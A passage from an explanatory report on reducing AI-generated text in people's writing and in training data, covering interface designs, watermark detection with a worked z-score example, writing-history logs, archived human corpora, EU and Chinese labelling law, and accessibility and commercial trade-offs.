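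This result is encouraging for a small design change, but the two assistants differed in both model and role, so one model playing two roles might have done just as well. More people with two assistants felt overwhelmed or confused, and one complained about suggestions that "suddenly pop up" from each in turn. The assistants also gave advice rather than text to insert, which probably kept the human share high in every group.

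### Showing writers what they have kept

Welzel and Vincent built an editor with a sidebar that shows, as someone types, how closely the draft matches any AI text they have consulted. Only four students tried it. One worked to lower the bars in the sidebar, and another noticed that a bar "jumped up" after a paste. A third concluded from the panel, "I could rely more on it". A display like this can show people that they rely on AI more or less than they thought, so it may increase AI use among those who thought they were already using too much.

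Such a display could help because people often misjudge how much a tool has influenced them. But a bar that measures shared wording would miss borrowed topics and arguments. A display alone also gives people no reason to rely less on the tool, unlike the bonus for originality in the camera-pitch trial.

### Watermarks

Provenance labels take a different approach. They leave people's use of AI unchanged and help developers decide afterwards which text to train on.

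A common type of watermark uses a secret key and the previous token to split the model's vocabulary into two halves, then nudges the model towards one of them. The split changes with every token, so readers notice nothing. Ordinary text takes about half of its tokens from the favored halves by chance. A detector that has the key counts the favored tokens, *g*, in a text of *T* tokens and calculates:

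z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

A higher *z* is less likely to occur by chance. With a threshold of 4, the detector would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. Suppose the watermark raises the favored share to 70%.

| Text | Expected favored tokens | z |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens of unedited AI text | 140 | 5.7 |
| The same text after a person rewrites the second half | 120 | 2.8 |
| A 400-token post containing an accepted suggestion of 8 tokens | 201.6 | 0.2 |

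The detector would identify the first text, usually miss the second and always miss the third. Scattered edits weaken the watermark more than rewriting a single block does, because changing one token also disrupts the check on the next. Watermarks survive more editing in longer texts, so they work best for bulk publishing, which has little to do with writing tools.

A spelling correction carries almost no watermark because it gives the model almost no choice of words, but an AI rewrite can carry a strong one even when every idea came from the writer. A developer would also need access to many companies' detectors to check for their watermarks, and anyone running an open model can leave the watermark out.

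### Writing records and protected collections

A writing-history record logs typing, pasting, deleting and accepted suggestions. Later edits don't make it less reliable, as long as they happen in the same program. If someone accepts ten words and later deletes six, the record can count the four that remain. The text editor in *Who Owns the Text?* kept such a record, which the researchers used to estimate the AI share of each text.

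Researchers already use such records to protect their data. In the story experiment, the team removed 40 of 467 stories because they showed signs of outside AI use or built on a suspect contribution. The signs included text that appeared in the box without any typing. The team also removed stories from several people about a dragon and a world without pain, which had nothing to do with the prompt. It identified these from the plot. A typing log can miss outside text if a person reads it in another window and types every word.

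Records also reveal abandoned sentences, pauses and second thoughts that most people would not want to publish. A summary with only the words "AI used" would repeat the mistake of the Copilot label, which covered both a corrected typo and a whole program. Records, like other labels, are also easily lost once the text leaves the editor.

The third option is to keep collections of text that people are known to have written. Pages saved before late 2022 contain very little AI text, and later editing can't alter an archived copy. But a pipeline that keeps only the newest version of a page may discard the human original, so developers who want the original have to prioritize the oldest copy.

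An old archive can't supply writing about new events, new slang or work by people who were children in 2022. Adding recent human text means checking where it came from, and paying people to write doesn't guarantee that a human wrote the text. Kumar and colleagues recruited 419 people but could use the essays of only 247, a loss they attribute largely to automated respondents on the recruitment site. Even a verified collection would do more to preserve the share of human-written text in training data than to preserve its variety, because the writers may have picked up habits from AI text.

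### Marking AI text under EU law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that machines can detect. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the article's duties have applied since August 2, 2026. An amendment that came into force in July gave systems already on the market more time for marking. They had until December 2, according to the law firm Garrigues, while newer systems had to comply at once. The marking duty now covers both new and established writing tools.

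The law exempts systems that perform "an assistive function for standard editing" or don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* gives spelling and grammar correction as examples of standard editing. Mixing in human writing doesn't otherwise exempt a provider, because the full guidelines count AI text combined with human material as synthetic content (European Commission, 2026).

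The table uses the five versions of the library complaint to show how the rules might apply to coauthored text. This reading is plausible, but no court has yet tested it on cases like these.

| Version | Does the tool have to mark its output? |
|---|---|
| Spelling correction | No, this is standard editing |
| Six-word phrase accepted at the cursor | Unclear, because the phrase is short but changes the meaning |
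| Formal rewrite | Probably, if it substantially alters the meaning |
| AI draft that the resident edits | Yes, though the editing may remove the mark |
| Fully generated post | Yes |

The guidelines list text auto-completion among the systems that don't have to tell users they are dealing with an AI. The duty to mark output is separate, so this exemption doesn't settle the second row. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that short outputs such as captions and interface labels need no mark, but that may not extend to a phrase in the middle of someone's argument.

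The exception also depends on a distinction between correcting a text and changing its meaning, which writing tools handle badly. Abdulhai and colleagues found that a model told to correct only grammar can still change what a text means. A company may therefore classify a feature as proofreading in good faith and still release unmarked text with a changed meaning. Gmail's proofreading feature is a borderline case because it also works on word choice and sentence structure.

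Visible labels are even rarer. People and organisations that publish AI text on matters of public interest must disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. In its commentary on the draft guidelines, the law firm Greenberg Traurig says that only "genuine, substantive editorial oversight" would qualify. The resident complaining about the library has no duty to disclose, because the Act exempts purely personal use. A shop describing its shoes has no such duty either, because that isn't a matter of public interest.

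The Commission lists the groups it expects to benefit from marking, including readers, researchers, platforms, search engines and rightsholders. The list is open-ended but doesn't include developers looking for human text to train on. They could still use the marks, but they could infer little from a missing one, because the text might be human, exempt, older than the law, or edited until the mark was gone.

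### China's labelling rules and the law on interfaces

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 1, 2025, require both AI services and publishing platforms to label AI-generated text. Services that generate text must add a visible notice and put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for that metadata. They label a post as AI-generated if they find it, as possibly AI-generated if the user declares it, and as suspected if they detect other traces of AI generation.

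A user who accepts responsibility for labelling the text can ask for it without the visible notice, but the service must then keep a log for at least six months. The system works better for files than for pasted text, because pasting a paragraph into a web form leaves the metadata behind. The platform then has to rely on the user's honesty or on a detector. A label for the whole post also can't show whether the model wrote one sentence or all of them.

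Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to choose freely. It covers services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces, but not private email or word processors. A drafting tool that is on by default but has an obvious off switch would probably be lawful. Repeated prompts after someone has said no, or an off switch buried several menus deep, would be easier to challenge.

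The AI Act also bans manipulative AI techniques, but only those that distort people's behavior in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Making a cover letter bland doesn't meet that standard. Data protection law is stricter about defaults, because consent to the use of personal data requires an active choice, not a pre-ticked box. This is why some Gmail users in Europe start with smart features off. European law therefore restricts companies more in reading people's email than in offering to write it.

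### Who loses when help is harder to reach

Turning AI help off by default takes away some of its benefits. Writers find the work easier with help, and their essays often improve. On the job site, offering employers a draft increased posting most among those from outside the main English-speaking countries. Accepting a predicted phrase can save painful effort for people who have difficulty typing, and word prediction was an accessibility aid long before chatbots existed. Someone with dyslexia may write in public only if help is readily available.

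These are also the people whom friction harms most. A slider that needs 225 movements is irritating for one writer and unusable for another with a tremor. Even a buried setting does more harm to someone who struggles to read the menu. A platform could reduce this harm by asking about writing help during setup, remembering the answer on every device and never making people justify it.

Writing tools tend to bundle spelling correction, word prediction and full drafts. A tool could instead turn on the first two by default and offer full drafts on request. That would keep much of the accessibility benefit and avoid the largest additions of AI text. This setup would be less useful to someone who needs a whole letter in a second language, so the drafting button should still be easy to find.

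Provenance labels also have drawbacks for the same groups. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 posts come from second-language writers, who use a marked AI tool for 60% of their posts, while everyone else uses it for 20%. A developer who discards every marked post keeps 80 posts by second-language writers and 640 by others, so the second-language share falls from 20% to 11%. The filter would raise the share of human-written text in the corpus but make its authors less varied.

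Stephenson Harwood reports that AI translations need no mark under the EU's exceptions. Someone who writes a post in Spanish and has an AI translate it could therefore pass the filter, while someone who writes in English and then asks for a rewrite could fail it.

### Why companies keep the tools on

Companies have good commercial reasons to make AI tools prominent. They can't easily charge for an assistant that nobody notices, and Freelancer.com reserved its letter-writing button for more expensive memberships. High usage helps justify the cost of building the tools, and records of accepted suggestions can help train the next model where the terms allow it. A marketplace may also want more posts, although the job site's extra posts led to no more hires.

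For these reasons, companies are much more likely to adopt some of the options above than others. Style matching makes people accept more suggestions and feel more ownership of the text, so it appeals to both the company and the customer, but it also adds AI text. Having people hold down a button for up to a minute also increased their sense of ownership, but it took effort and frustrated them, so no company is likely to adopt it voluntarily.

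However, companies sometimes have commercial reasons to generate less AI text. Every inline suggestion uses computing power, even if the writer ignores it, so a tool that waits for a request is cheaper to run. Customers may also say they want less AI, as Microsoft said they did about text predictions.
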